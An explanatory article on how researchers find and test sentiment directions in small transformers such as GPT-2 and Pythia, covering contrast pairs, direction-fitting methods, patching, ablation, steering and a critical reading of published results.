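# Sentiment directions and steering vectors in small transformers

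## Background: internal states, directions and interventions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how they produce the output. Sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, is a convenient property to look for because a researcher can often flip it by changing a single word. If a model's states on favourable text differ from its states on unfavourable text in a consistent way, the difference is also a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. A sentiment direction is such an arrow scaled to length one. A steering vector is an arrow that a researcher adds to the states while the model runs to change what it writes.

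Much of the evidence on sentiment directions in small models comes from one project. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) first described it, and *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) revised that account, dropping some experiments and adding others. The project mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family of models built for research on training and scale. These models are tiny by present standards, so a researcher can rerun them thousands of times with one number changed, as the experiments require.

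### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2, a leading space is part of the token, so "Hello" at the start of a text and " Hello" after another word are different tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position.

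GPT-2 small has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 tokens of text, according to the default configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. It has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Hugging Face's model card. Nearly 39 million of them are in the table of token embeddings.

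The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written:

state after layer L = embedding + outputs of all attention heads and MLPs up to layer L

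Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every position j up to and including i. These weights sum to one and form the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, from the state x_j at each of those positions. This vector is shorter than the state, with 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the value vectors by a second matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. (This leaves out a normalisation step before each layer.) The attention pattern determines where a head takes information from, while the value vectors and W_O determine what it copies, so an experimenter can freeze the pattern and change the value vectors.

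The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It passes the state at each position separately through a bank of non-linear units called neurons, then adds the result back to that state. There are usually four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the final state at the last position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

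Information flows only forwards through the text. In "This movie was great", the state at "movie" is the same whatever adjective follows, so it cannot encode whether the review is positive or negative. If "movie" appears again later in the prompt, the state there can encode this because it comes after the adjective.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it accordingly, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect any one of the 768 numbers to mean something by itself. A property such as sentiment is more likely to lie along a direction that combines many of them.

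### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their internal states. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses of this idea. The first is that differences between vectors line up, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". The second is measurement, in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, can estimate whether the concept is present. The third is intervention, in which adding a suitable vector changes the concept (switching the output from English to French, say) and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues prove that the three senses are connected under certain assumptions, but showing one of them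 in a real model does not establish the others.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified mathematical model of text, that next-word prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together promote linear representations of concepts. This makes the linear representation hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of hypotheses about different mathematical objects, and that "linear" need not mean one-dimensional. For example, some models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which requires two dimensions rather than a single direction. Sentiment seems more likely to be one-dimensional because it has two opposite poles,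 but experiments need to test this.

The best-known precedent is the "sentiment neuron" described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, without any sentiment labels. One unit tracked sentiment, and a simple threshold on it classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write negative reviews that sometimes included favourable sentences. Unlike a transformer, the network was recurrent (a multiplicative LSTM), carrying one hidden state along the text and updating it byte by byte. Radford and colleagues suggested that the update rule, which operates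 on each unit separately, may encourage the network to represent concepts in single units. A transformer's residual stream has no such feature, so it is natural to look there for a sentiment direction instead.

### Contrast pairs, projections and the logit difference

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Tigges and colleagues keep the two prompts equal in length and format, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest way to get a direction from many such prompts is to take the mean difference, which is the average state on the positive prompts minus the average state on the negative ones. The subtraction cancels whatever both groups share, but it keeps anything that varies with sentiment. If all the positive prompts were about comedies and all the negative ones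 about war films, the difference would mix sentiment with genre, and no later calculation on the same prompts could separate them.

Dividing the mean difference by its length gives a unit vector d. The projection of a state h onto d is the dot product h·d, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This reduces the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 state to one, which Tigges and colleagues call the sentiment activation.

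On the output side the usual measure is the logit difference. For n positive answer words p₁, …, pₙ and n negative ones q₁, …, qₙ it is

(1/n) Σᵢ [logit(pᵢ) − logit(qᵢ)]

When one positive word is compared with one negative word, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "great" has a logit of 14 and "terrible" 11, the difference is 3, and the model gives "great" about twenty times the probability of "terrible". Suppose an intervention reduces the difference to 1. The ratio falls below three, but accuracy does not change because "great" is still more probable. Tigges and colleagues prefer the logit difference because it captures shifts too small to change the model's answer.

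### Four interventions

All four interventions change a state partway through a run, then let the remaining layers finish the computation. Below, h is the state at a chosen layer and position, and h′ is the state at the same place in a run on another prompt.

Whole-state patching replaces h with h′. The experimenter runs the source prompt and stores h′, then runs the base prompt, overwrites h at the chosen place, and records how far the logit difference moves. This doesn't require finding or training a direction, so it transfers only what the model computed at that place. The size of the shift depends heavily on the place chosen. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with a film review run through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, where the base and source prompts differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching every position of one layer moves the logit difference exactly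 as far as replacing the whole prompt would, because the output has no other source of information about the prompt. Patching only the adjective or only the verb at layer 2 moves it about half as far, because later layers still read the other word from the base prompt.

Directional patching changes only the value along d:

h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d

The middle term removes the original sentiment activation, and the last term adds the one from the other prompt. Everything orthogonal to d stays the same. The direction d may be a mean difference or come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains d so that this patch changes the output as intended.

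Directional ablation removes the value along d without inserting one from a second prompt. Zero ablation gives h − (h·d)d. Mean ablation gives h − (h·d)d + m d, where m is the average sentiment activation over a set of texts.

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the internal state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector can be a mean difference or the difference between the states on just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Patching and ablation set the sentiment activation to a chosen value, whereas steering shifts it by the same amount regardless of its starting value, so steering toward positive sentiment raises the activation even for a text that is already very positive.

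An example with two dimensions instead of 768 shows the differences. Let the average state be (4, 5) on positive prompts and (1, 1) on negative ones. The mean difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). The positive mean has a sentiment activation of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the negative mean has 1.4. The state h = (2, 1) has an activation of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, close to that of the negative mean. Let h′ be the positive mean, let v be the mean difference with α = 1, and let m be 3.9, halfway between the activations of the two class means.

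| Intervention | Calculation | New state | Sentiment activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Whole-state patching | h′ | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Directional patching | (2, 1) − 2d + 6.4d | (4.64, 4.52) | 6.4 |
| Zero ablation | (2, 1) − 2d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (2, 1) − 2d + 3.9d | (3.14, 2.52) | 3.9 |
| Steering | (2, 1) + (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 7 |

Both kinds of patching give an activation of 6.4, but the resulting states differ because directional patching keeps the rest of h. Steering overshoots the positive mean. Although zero ablation is meant to remove sentiment, it leaves the state looking more negative than a typical negative prompt, because zero is below the negative mean of 1.4. Mean ablation avoids this if the average comes from a balanced set of texts.

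The results also depend to different degrees on how one measures lengths and angles. Park and colleagues show that training fixes the vectors at a model's output only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates (with a matching change in the unembedding), so the training objective doesn't determine which vectors are at right angles. Suppose one doubles the second coordinate throughout the example. Steering then gives (5, 10), which is the old (5, 5) in new units. Zero ablation gives about (1.10, −0.41), which is (1.10, −0.21) in the old units instead of the earlier (0.8, −0.6). Adding the mean difference is the same operation in any coordinates, but removing a direction is not, because it requires a decision about what counts as the rest of the state. Yao and colleagues find both operations in a well-known study of how models refuse requests. The researchers in that study added a vector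 at full length in one experiment, projected out its normalised version in another, and counted both as evidence for a single direction. Yao and colleagues argue that both operations are legitimate but rest on different assumptions.

### Three claims that a result might support

The weakest claim is that an observer can read sentiment from the state. Sentiment activations that separate positive from negative reviews establish this claim, but they do not show that later layers use the information. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the logit difference depended only on the component perpendicular to d, 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, which is 0.2 for both the positive and negative means. The sentiment activation would still separate the two groups, but patching, ablation or steering along d could not change the output.

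A stronger claim is that changing the state changes the output. Only an intervention can show this, and only for the prompts, layer and size of change tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a successful steering vector as a control handle. They mean that the output varies with α, but that the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

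The strongest claim is that the model uses this state in this way without intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors calibrated to change a model's answers were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in its states. Steering at natural scale and patching in the target state at a single layer both had effects near zero, although patching it through all later layers produced the target answer on every prompt. Changing the answer with an oversized vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector recreates a state the model would reach by itself.

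Directional patching comes closer because it inserts a value that the model computed for a real prompt, though there may be no prompt that produces that value together with the rest of h. The result shows that the inserted value is enough to shift the output, but the model may also reach the same answer in other ways. Ablation tests more directly whether the model relies on the value. If performance collapses when the value along d is removed, the intact model was probably relying on it, unless the ablated states are so unusual that they disrupt the computation for another reason. Researchers often blur these distinctions when they write. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Verbs such as "encodes" were a common cause,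 because a reader can take "the model encodes sentiment here" in any of the three senses.

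## Finding a sentiment direction from a few dozen adjectives

To find a sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues needed prompts that differ in sentiment and in as little else as possible. They generated them from a single template:

I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is

The adjective and the verb in every review are either both positive ("incredible" and "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible" and "hated"). A model that picks up the review's sentiment should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Tigges and colleagues call the dataset ToyMovieReview. It was the simplest task they could think of that would bring out sentiment in the smallest models using only next-word prediction.

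Tigges and colleagues (2023) published their full word lists, which contain 55 adjectives for fitting directions, 30 adjectives for testing them, and eight verbs. The fitting adjectives are 31 positive and 24 negative words, although the text of both versions of the paper mentions 30 of each. Most are plainly evaluative, like "superb" and "dreadful", but "adequate" and "decent" also count as positive. The test adjectives are less clearly evaluative, with "modern" and "crisp" listed as positive and "ancient" and "noisy" as negative. The ten answer words used for the logit difference, such as "great" and "awful", are all among the fitting adjectives.

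The researchers read the residual stream at the adjective and kept the states at the verb for testing. Tigges's public code for the project, *eliciting-latent-sentiment*, fits a separate direction for each combination of model, method, training set, token position and layer. GPT-2 small therefore has a sentiment direction for each layer and method rather than a single one.

Every prompt begins with the same five words, and information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so at a given layer the state at the adjective depends only on the adjective. The 55 fitting adjectives give 55 different states, in a space of 768 dimensions for GPT-2 small. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of them, such as adjectives starting with A to M and all the others. Perfect separation of the fitting adjectives is therefore no evidence that the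 model represents sentiment, so the direction has to be tested on words that weren't used to fit it.

### Four ways to fit a direction

Let P be the set of positive prompts, N the set of negative prompts, and a_x the state at the adjective in prompt x at a chosen layer. Four of the methods use only these states.

In this notation the mean difference is

(1/|P|) Σ_{x∈P} a_x − (1/|N|) Σ_{x∈N} a_x

2-means clustering ignores the labels. It looks for two centres, c₀ and c₁, that make the total squared distance from each state to its nearest centre as small as possible:

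Σ_x min(‖a_x − c₀‖², ‖a_x − c₁‖²)

The usual algorithm assigns every state to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. The direction is c₁ − c₀. If the two clusters match the positive and negative labels exactly, this is the mean difference, possibly with the opposite sign.

Logistic regression is a linear probe. It gives each state a probability of being positive,

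1 / (1 + exp(−w·a_x))

and training adjusts the weights w so that this probability is high for the prompts in P and low for those in N. The direction is w/‖w‖.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also does not use the labels. Its first component is the unit vector u along which the states vary most, which is the u that maximises Σ_x ((a_x − ā)·u)², where ā is the average state.

An example with four adjectives shows how these methods can find different directions. Suppose the two positive adjectives have states (2, 5) and (2, −5), the two negative ones have (−2, 5) and (−2, −5), and the second coordinate reflects how common the word is. The mean difference is (4, 0), which lies along the horizontal sentiment axis, and logistic regression finds the same axis. But the states vary more vertically, so PCA finds the vertical axis. 2-means does too, because it groups the two common words together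 and the two rare words together. PCA and 2-means find sentiment only if it is the largest difference among the adjectives. Even then, someone has to look at the words to see which end is positive.

DAS, the fifth method, trains the direction using the effect that patching along it has on the model's output. Training a linear probe involves no such intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this difference matters more than the usual distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods, which would group DAS with the probe. Because it is trained this way, DAS could find a different direction even if the other four methods agreed perfectly.

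### How closely the methods agree

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to right angles. With 768 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.04 in magnitude.

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions in the first layer of five models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-2.8b, and the open models Qwen-1.8B (Alibaba), Gemma-2B (Google) and StableLM-3B (Stability AI). The table gives the cosine similarities between the directions in percent.

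| Directions compared | GPT-2 small | Pythia-2.8b | Qwen-1.8B | Gemma-2B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference and logistic regression | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| Mean difference and 2-means | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.9 | 84.9 | 49.5 |
| Mean difference and PCA | 94.6 | 79.5 | not given | not given | 80.8 |
| Mean difference and DAS | 86.9 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| Logistic regression and 2-means | 79.4 | 95.1 | 68.5 | 45.8 | 47.6 |
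| 2-means and DAS | 72.6 | 82.4 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Highest value with a random direction | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Tigges and colleagues infer that the methods all give "noisy approximations of the same direction". The evidence for this is good in GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b. Even the lowest value for GPT-2 small, 72.6%, is about twenty times what chance would typically produce. PCA and 2-means don't use labels, so they could have found a direction for word frequency or anything else. Their results were still close to those of the methods that used labels, so sentiment must be one of the largest differences among these adjectives.

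The near-perfect match between mean difference and logistic regression is less informative than it looks, because the two methods are not independent. When the classes are balanced and the weights start at zero, the first training step of logistic regression points exactly along the mean difference. A penalty on large weights, which is a common default, then keeps the solution near that direction.

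A cosine of 72.6% corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, with only about half of one vector's squared length lying along the other. For 2-means and DAS in StableLM-3B, the angle is about 73 degrees and the share is 9%. The 2-means and mean-difference directions would coincide if the clusters matched the labels. Their cosine in StableLM-3B is 49.5%, so the clusters must mix positive and negative adjectives, and sentiment was not the main division that 2-means found there.

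If the differences between methods were noise, refitting a single method on a different half of the adjectives would change its direction about as much as switching methods does. Cosines between methods fitted on the same 55 words can't test this. They also can't reveal shared errors, because any other difference between the two word lists, such as formality, would affect all the directions and make them more similar. Tigges and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity is misleading when vectors share a common offset. This is a problem for raw states, but not for the mean difference or the difference between two cluster centres, because the subtraction removes the offset.

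A larger and more varied dataset gives some idea of how stable a mean difference can be. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events, each in eight versions that differ in tone or intended reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they computed a direction from 155 of the events and compared it with the average positive-negative difference on held-out events. The median cosine was between 0.953 and 0.975. Yet the same direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between an individual positive text and its negative partner. The remainder carried information about tone and audience. Averaging cancels whatever is particular to one event or wording, so finding the same direction again shows that the averages agree, even if that direction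 is a small part of any single contrast. Whole passages differ in many more ways than two adjectives in a fixed template do, so these percentages do not carry over to GPT-2.

### Testing the direction on other words

Tigges and colleagues first ran PCA on GPT-2 small's embeddings of the adjectives used for fitting and plotted the words on two components. The positive adjectives formed a tight group and the negative ones a looser group. Unseen adjectives such as "impressive" and "appalling" fell on the correct side, and so did verbs such as "loved" and "despised".

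They then measured how often the 2-means clusters fitted on adjectives classified new words correctly. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on held-out adjectives was 100% at the embedding and at every layer up to the ninth, and 91.7% after layers 10 and 11. Accuracy on verbs was 83.3% at the embedding and 100% after each of the first eleven layers. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each test used about a dozen prompts. If so, an accuracy of 91.7% would mean a single mistake.

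The verb results are also less independent than they seem. In the template, the verb follows an adjective of the same sentiment, so from the first layer onwards attention can copy information from "incredible" into the state at "enjoyed". Only the 83.3% at the embedding comes from the verb alone.

Adverbs are a harder and cleaner test. In the prompt "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", nothing before the adverb indicates the sentiment. Accuracy in GPT-2 small started at chance (50%) at the embedding, rose unevenly to 79% after layer 4, fell to 58% after layer 5 and peaked at 84% after layer 6. After layers 7 to 11 it was between 60% and 71%. Accuracy in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, stayed near chance through layer 5 and reached 95% after layer 11, with large swings in between and afterwards.

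With 38 prompts, guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 8 points, so many of the middling values in GPT-2 small are hard to distinguish from chance. The peak of 84% is too high to be chance, even as the best of thirteen attempts. Something about adjectives therefore carries over to adverbs. The effect is strongest in the middle of the network rather than at the embedding, which counts against the idea that the direction is only a property of the token embeddings.

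The accuracy of 2-means fell to 33% on adjectives, 58% on verbs and 32% on adverbs when it was applied to the states after the last layer of GPT-2 small. This is probably because the final state feeds directly into the unembedding and is used to predict the next token, which is a comma after both "this movie was superb" and "this movie was dreadful". Since 2-means has no labels, it splits the states by whatever differs most, which may no longer be sentiment.

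### Tokens from ordinary web text

The template words are all adjectives, verbs and adverbs chosen for their sentiment. To see what else lies along the direction, Tigges and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They computed the sentiment activation of its tokens in GPT-2 small's first layer, divided the range into 20 equal-width intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative, using a 20-token window as context. (The prompt printed in 2024 also includes "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" as options.) The 2023 version mentions only a cursory human check of these labels.

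Negative tokens dominated one end of the range of sentiment activations and positive tokens the other, with a wide neutral stretch between them. The extremes included words unrelated to film reviews, such as "remission" and "migraine", and names with strong associations, such as Disney and Assad. Tigges and colleagues take the neutral stretch as a sign of superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A word with no sentiment can then have a small sentiment activation because of an unrelated feature.

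For a numerical score, they treated the top and bottom 0.1% of tokens by activation as two predicted classes and counted how often GPT-4's labels agreed. The table shows the percentage accuracies from both versions.

| Method | GPT-2 small (2023) | GPT-2 small (2024) | Pythia-2.8b (2024) | Gemma-2B (2024) | StableLM-3B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-means | 78 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 77.7 |
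| PCA | 81 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| Mean difference | 80 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| DAS | 86 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 92.9 | 83.6 |

The two versions give different figures for GPT-2 small, and the differences are too large to be explained by rounding. DAS is second best in 2023 and the worst in 2024. The 2024 figures for GPT-2 small are identical, to the decimal, to those for Pythia-2.8b. The 2024 claim that GPT-2 small achieves over 90% is based only on logistic regression, which scored 89% in 2023. The safest summary is that the extremes of the direction match GPT-4's labels roughly 80% to 90% of the time. These scores exclude the other 99.8% of tokens, so they do not measure how many positive and negative words the direction misses.

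In the Gemma-2B column, the 2-means and logistic regression directions have a cosine of only 45.8%, yet they classify tokens about equally well. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two methods have found the same direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a more extreme case outside sentiment, in which steering vectors trained by optimisation were almost orthogonal to mean-difference vectors (absolute cosines of at most 0.04) but had comparable effects on behaviour.

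Newer work also suggests that readable sentiment extends beyond a single direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives a direction for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, by running PCA on the average states for nine emotions. In Qwen3-4B, a probe that used the full state scored 0.909 at separating positive from negative film reviews, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed the valence direction and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907. The drop was tiny, though larger than the drop from removing random directions, so a probe can still find sentiment outside the valence direction.

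The same recipe found no detectable valence direction in Pythia, where Tigges and colleagues had found a sentiment direction with several methods. It uses emotional stories rather than single adjectives, and its PCA on nine emotion averages finds valence only if valence is the main way the emotions differ. The failure does not refute the earlier result, but findings in a small model can depend on the prompts.

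### One feature or two

All of these methods produce a line with a positive end and a negative end. The model might represent sentiment as one two-ended feature or as separate features for positive and negative words, and a difference vector can't be used to determine which.

Let p be the arrow from the average neutral state to the average positive state, and n the arrow from the same neutral state to the average negative state. Tigges and colleagues write them as

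p = x + y and n = x − y

where y is the sentiment direction and x is a direction for "valenced words", that is, words with strong sentiment of either kind. Solving for the two parts gives x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. The mean difference is p − n = 2y, so x cancels.

Suppose the model has a single two-ended feature, with p = (0, 3) for positive adjectives and n = (0, −3) for negative ones. Or suppose it has two separate features at right angles, with p = (3, 3) and n = (3, −3). The difference p − n is (0, 6) in both cases. We can't distinguish them from the fitting adjectives, which include no neutral words. With a neutral baseline, we could compute the midpoint x = (p + n)/2 relative to it, which is zero in the first case and (3, 0) in the second.

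Tigges and colleagues report that a direction for valenced words exists in practice, and conclude that the choice between one feature and two is not well defined. The positive and negative directions, p and n, determine the valence and sentiment directions, x and y, and the reverse. This is right as geometry, since both pairs describe the same plane, but it leaves open how later layers use that plane. For instance, a layer might respond to p and ignore n. The sentiment direction alone also can't separate a mixed review from a neutral one, because a text that is both strongly positive and strongly negative shifts the state by p + n = 2x, which leaves its sentiment activation the same as that of a text with no sentiment.

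A related test on GPT-2 small used DAS to train subspaces of more than one dimension. The extra dimensions improved the results on the movie-review adjectives but not on the adverb prompts. This suggests that the part of sentiment that carries over between tasks is close to one-dimensional, at least in its effect on the output.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) paired each prompt reporting good or bad news, such as acceptance into a PhD programme or rejection from it, with a neutral baseline on the same topic, such as receiving an email about the programme. In three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, patching the good-news state into the neutral run had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, compared with 14% to 27% for bad news. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are "not two ends of a single valence axis".

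That conclusion goes further than the measurements, which locate effects by layer but do not give the angle between p and n. The two could point in exactly opposite directions and still have their largest effects at different layers. The layer where an effect peaks also depends on which token positions the patch covers, because replacing every position has the same effect at any layer. One of Venkatesh's results also fits a single axis quite well. Subtracting the good-news direction from neutral prompts moved 70% to 84% of them towards the negative answer words, although that list consists mostly of flat words such as "okay" and "noted".

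*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) later found nearly the opposite order. It used the unembedding to convert intermediate states directly into word scores, in base and tuned models of three sizes. Positive emotion words became readable first in four of the six models, but negative ones were the easiest to read by the end. So the order in which positive and negative sentiment appear seems to depend on how one measures it.

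Comparing p and n directly would be more informative, but it requires neutral words that match the adjectives in frequency and grammar. Otherwise x would also contain every other difference between the neutral and emotional words.

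## Swapping the sentiment value between two prompts

So far the evidence shows only that an observer can read sentiment along these directions. Tigges and colleagues used directional patching between prompts of opposite sentiment to find out whether the directions also affect the output. They tested the directions found from states alone and the one found by DAS, which is trained on swaps of the same kind.

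### How DAS trains a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to check whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Earlier researchers had swapped individual neurons between two runs, which can fail because the network spreads a variable over several neurons. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), transferring the first input should change the answer to "true". But swapping the first neuron gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Swapping along the rotated axis that corresponds to the first input gives 1.88, and the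 answer changes. DAS uses gradient descent to find such a rotation.

For a single dimension, finding the rotation amounts to finding one unit vector, θ. The version for sentiment works as follows:

1. Pair a positive prompt with a negative one and record the state at the adjective in both.
2. Run the negative prompt with its value along θ replaced by the positive prompt's value. Run the positive prompt with the negative prompt's value.
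3. Compute the logit difference D of each patched run, and add up the results over all pairs:

   M(θ) = Σ [D(negative prompt, positive value) − D(positive prompt, negative value)]

4. Work out which small change to θ would increase M most, move θ that way, rescale it to length one, and repeat.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. M is large when the positive value makes negative reviews end in words like "great" and the negative value makes positive reviews end in words like "terrible". (Tigges and colleagues write M as a sum over prompts x. The formula makes sense only if x is the prompt that supplies the value. If x were the prompt being run, training would favour directions that change nothing.)

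### The two scores

The first score is the percentage change in the logit difference:

100 × (D after patching − D of the base prompt) / (D of the source prompt − D of the base prompt)

Suppose the negative prompt has a logit difference of −3 and the positive one +3. If patching the negative prompt raises its logit difference to +3, the score is 100%. If patching raises it to 0, the score is 50% and the two answers are equally likely. If it reaches only −1, the score is 33% and the model still gives the negative answer.

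The second score is the share of prompts for which the logit difference changes sign. Geiger and colleagues used a similar measure, interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. In the symmetric example, the sign changes only if a prompt's first score is above 50%, so raising the first score from 45% to 55% on every prompt would raise the second from 0% to 100%.

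### Results on the template

The table gives both scores for Pythia-1.4b as percentages. "Template" refers to ToyMovieReview prompts with adjectives not used for fitting, and "Treebank" refers to phrases from real film reviews. The rows for mean difference and PCA appear only in the 2023 version.

| Method | Template: change in logit difference | Template: flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: flipped |
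|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 109.8 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4 | 95.5 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2 | 95.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| Mean difference | 73.9 | 81.8 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 86.4 | 30.8 | 16.8 |
| 2-means | 67.2 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 62.7 | 72.7 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On the template, swapping the value along the direction found by any of the sentiment methods changes most of the answers, while swapping it along a random direction has almost no effect. This is good evidence that the sentiment activation affects the output, and it is especially convincing for 2-means and PCA because they use neither the labels nor the model's answers. Pythia-1.4b has 2,048 dimensions, and replacing the value along a single direction is enough to reverse most of its answers.

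The differences between methods are less certain. The flip percentages on the template are all multiples of 1/22, which fits the 22 to 28 test prompts per model that Tanyel and Ayvaz found when they re-ran the code. So logistic regression flipped 19 prompts, mean difference 18 and 2-means 16. Tigges and colleagues also report the best result across Pythia-1.4b's 24 layers. Picking the highest of 24 noisy scores tends to overstate the effect, and a method's template and Treebank scores may come from different layers. The random direction's result suggests that this selection can't produce a large effect on its own, but it doesn't show how much the selection raises the other scores.

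Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the patch covers more of the prompt than Tigges and colleagues describe in their paper. They report patching the adjective and the verb, but the script that produced the published logit-difference scores uses results from patching every position in a layer, although they patched only the adjective during training. The patch therefore also changes the sentiment activation at the second "movie" and at the final "is", where the model produces its answer. The scores test the direction across the whole prompt and do not show that the adjective and verb alone produce the effect.

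Replacing the whole state at every position would score exactly 100%. DAS can score higher because it can leave out parts of the state that push the answer back. But the published figure may exceed 100% only because of noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction three times and got an average of 114.7%. The 95% interval, which allows for the choice of layer, is 85.0% to 137.4%.

### Results on real film reviews

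The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled the sentiment of every phrase. Tigges and colleagues reduced the labels to positive and negative and took the unique phrases from the test portion. They removed the 17% of phrases that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, then paired positive and negative phrases with the same number of tokens, giving 460 pairs. They put each phrase into the frame "Review Text: TEXT, Review Sentiment:" and measured the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative".

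This is a demanding test of the DAS direction, which was trained on single adjectives in one sentence frame, with answers like "great" and "terrible". The Treebank phrases have different wording and a different frame, and the answers are category labels. The direction still flipped 53.5% of the predictions, so it must do more than make "great" more likely after "This movie is".

The test uses only pairs in which the model classifies both phrases correctly, so every pair starts with opposite answers. Replacing the whole state at every position would flip 100% of them, and the DAS direction flips a little over half. Without this filter, some pairs would start with the same answer for both phrases, and a flip would no longer mean that sentiment had moved from one to the other.

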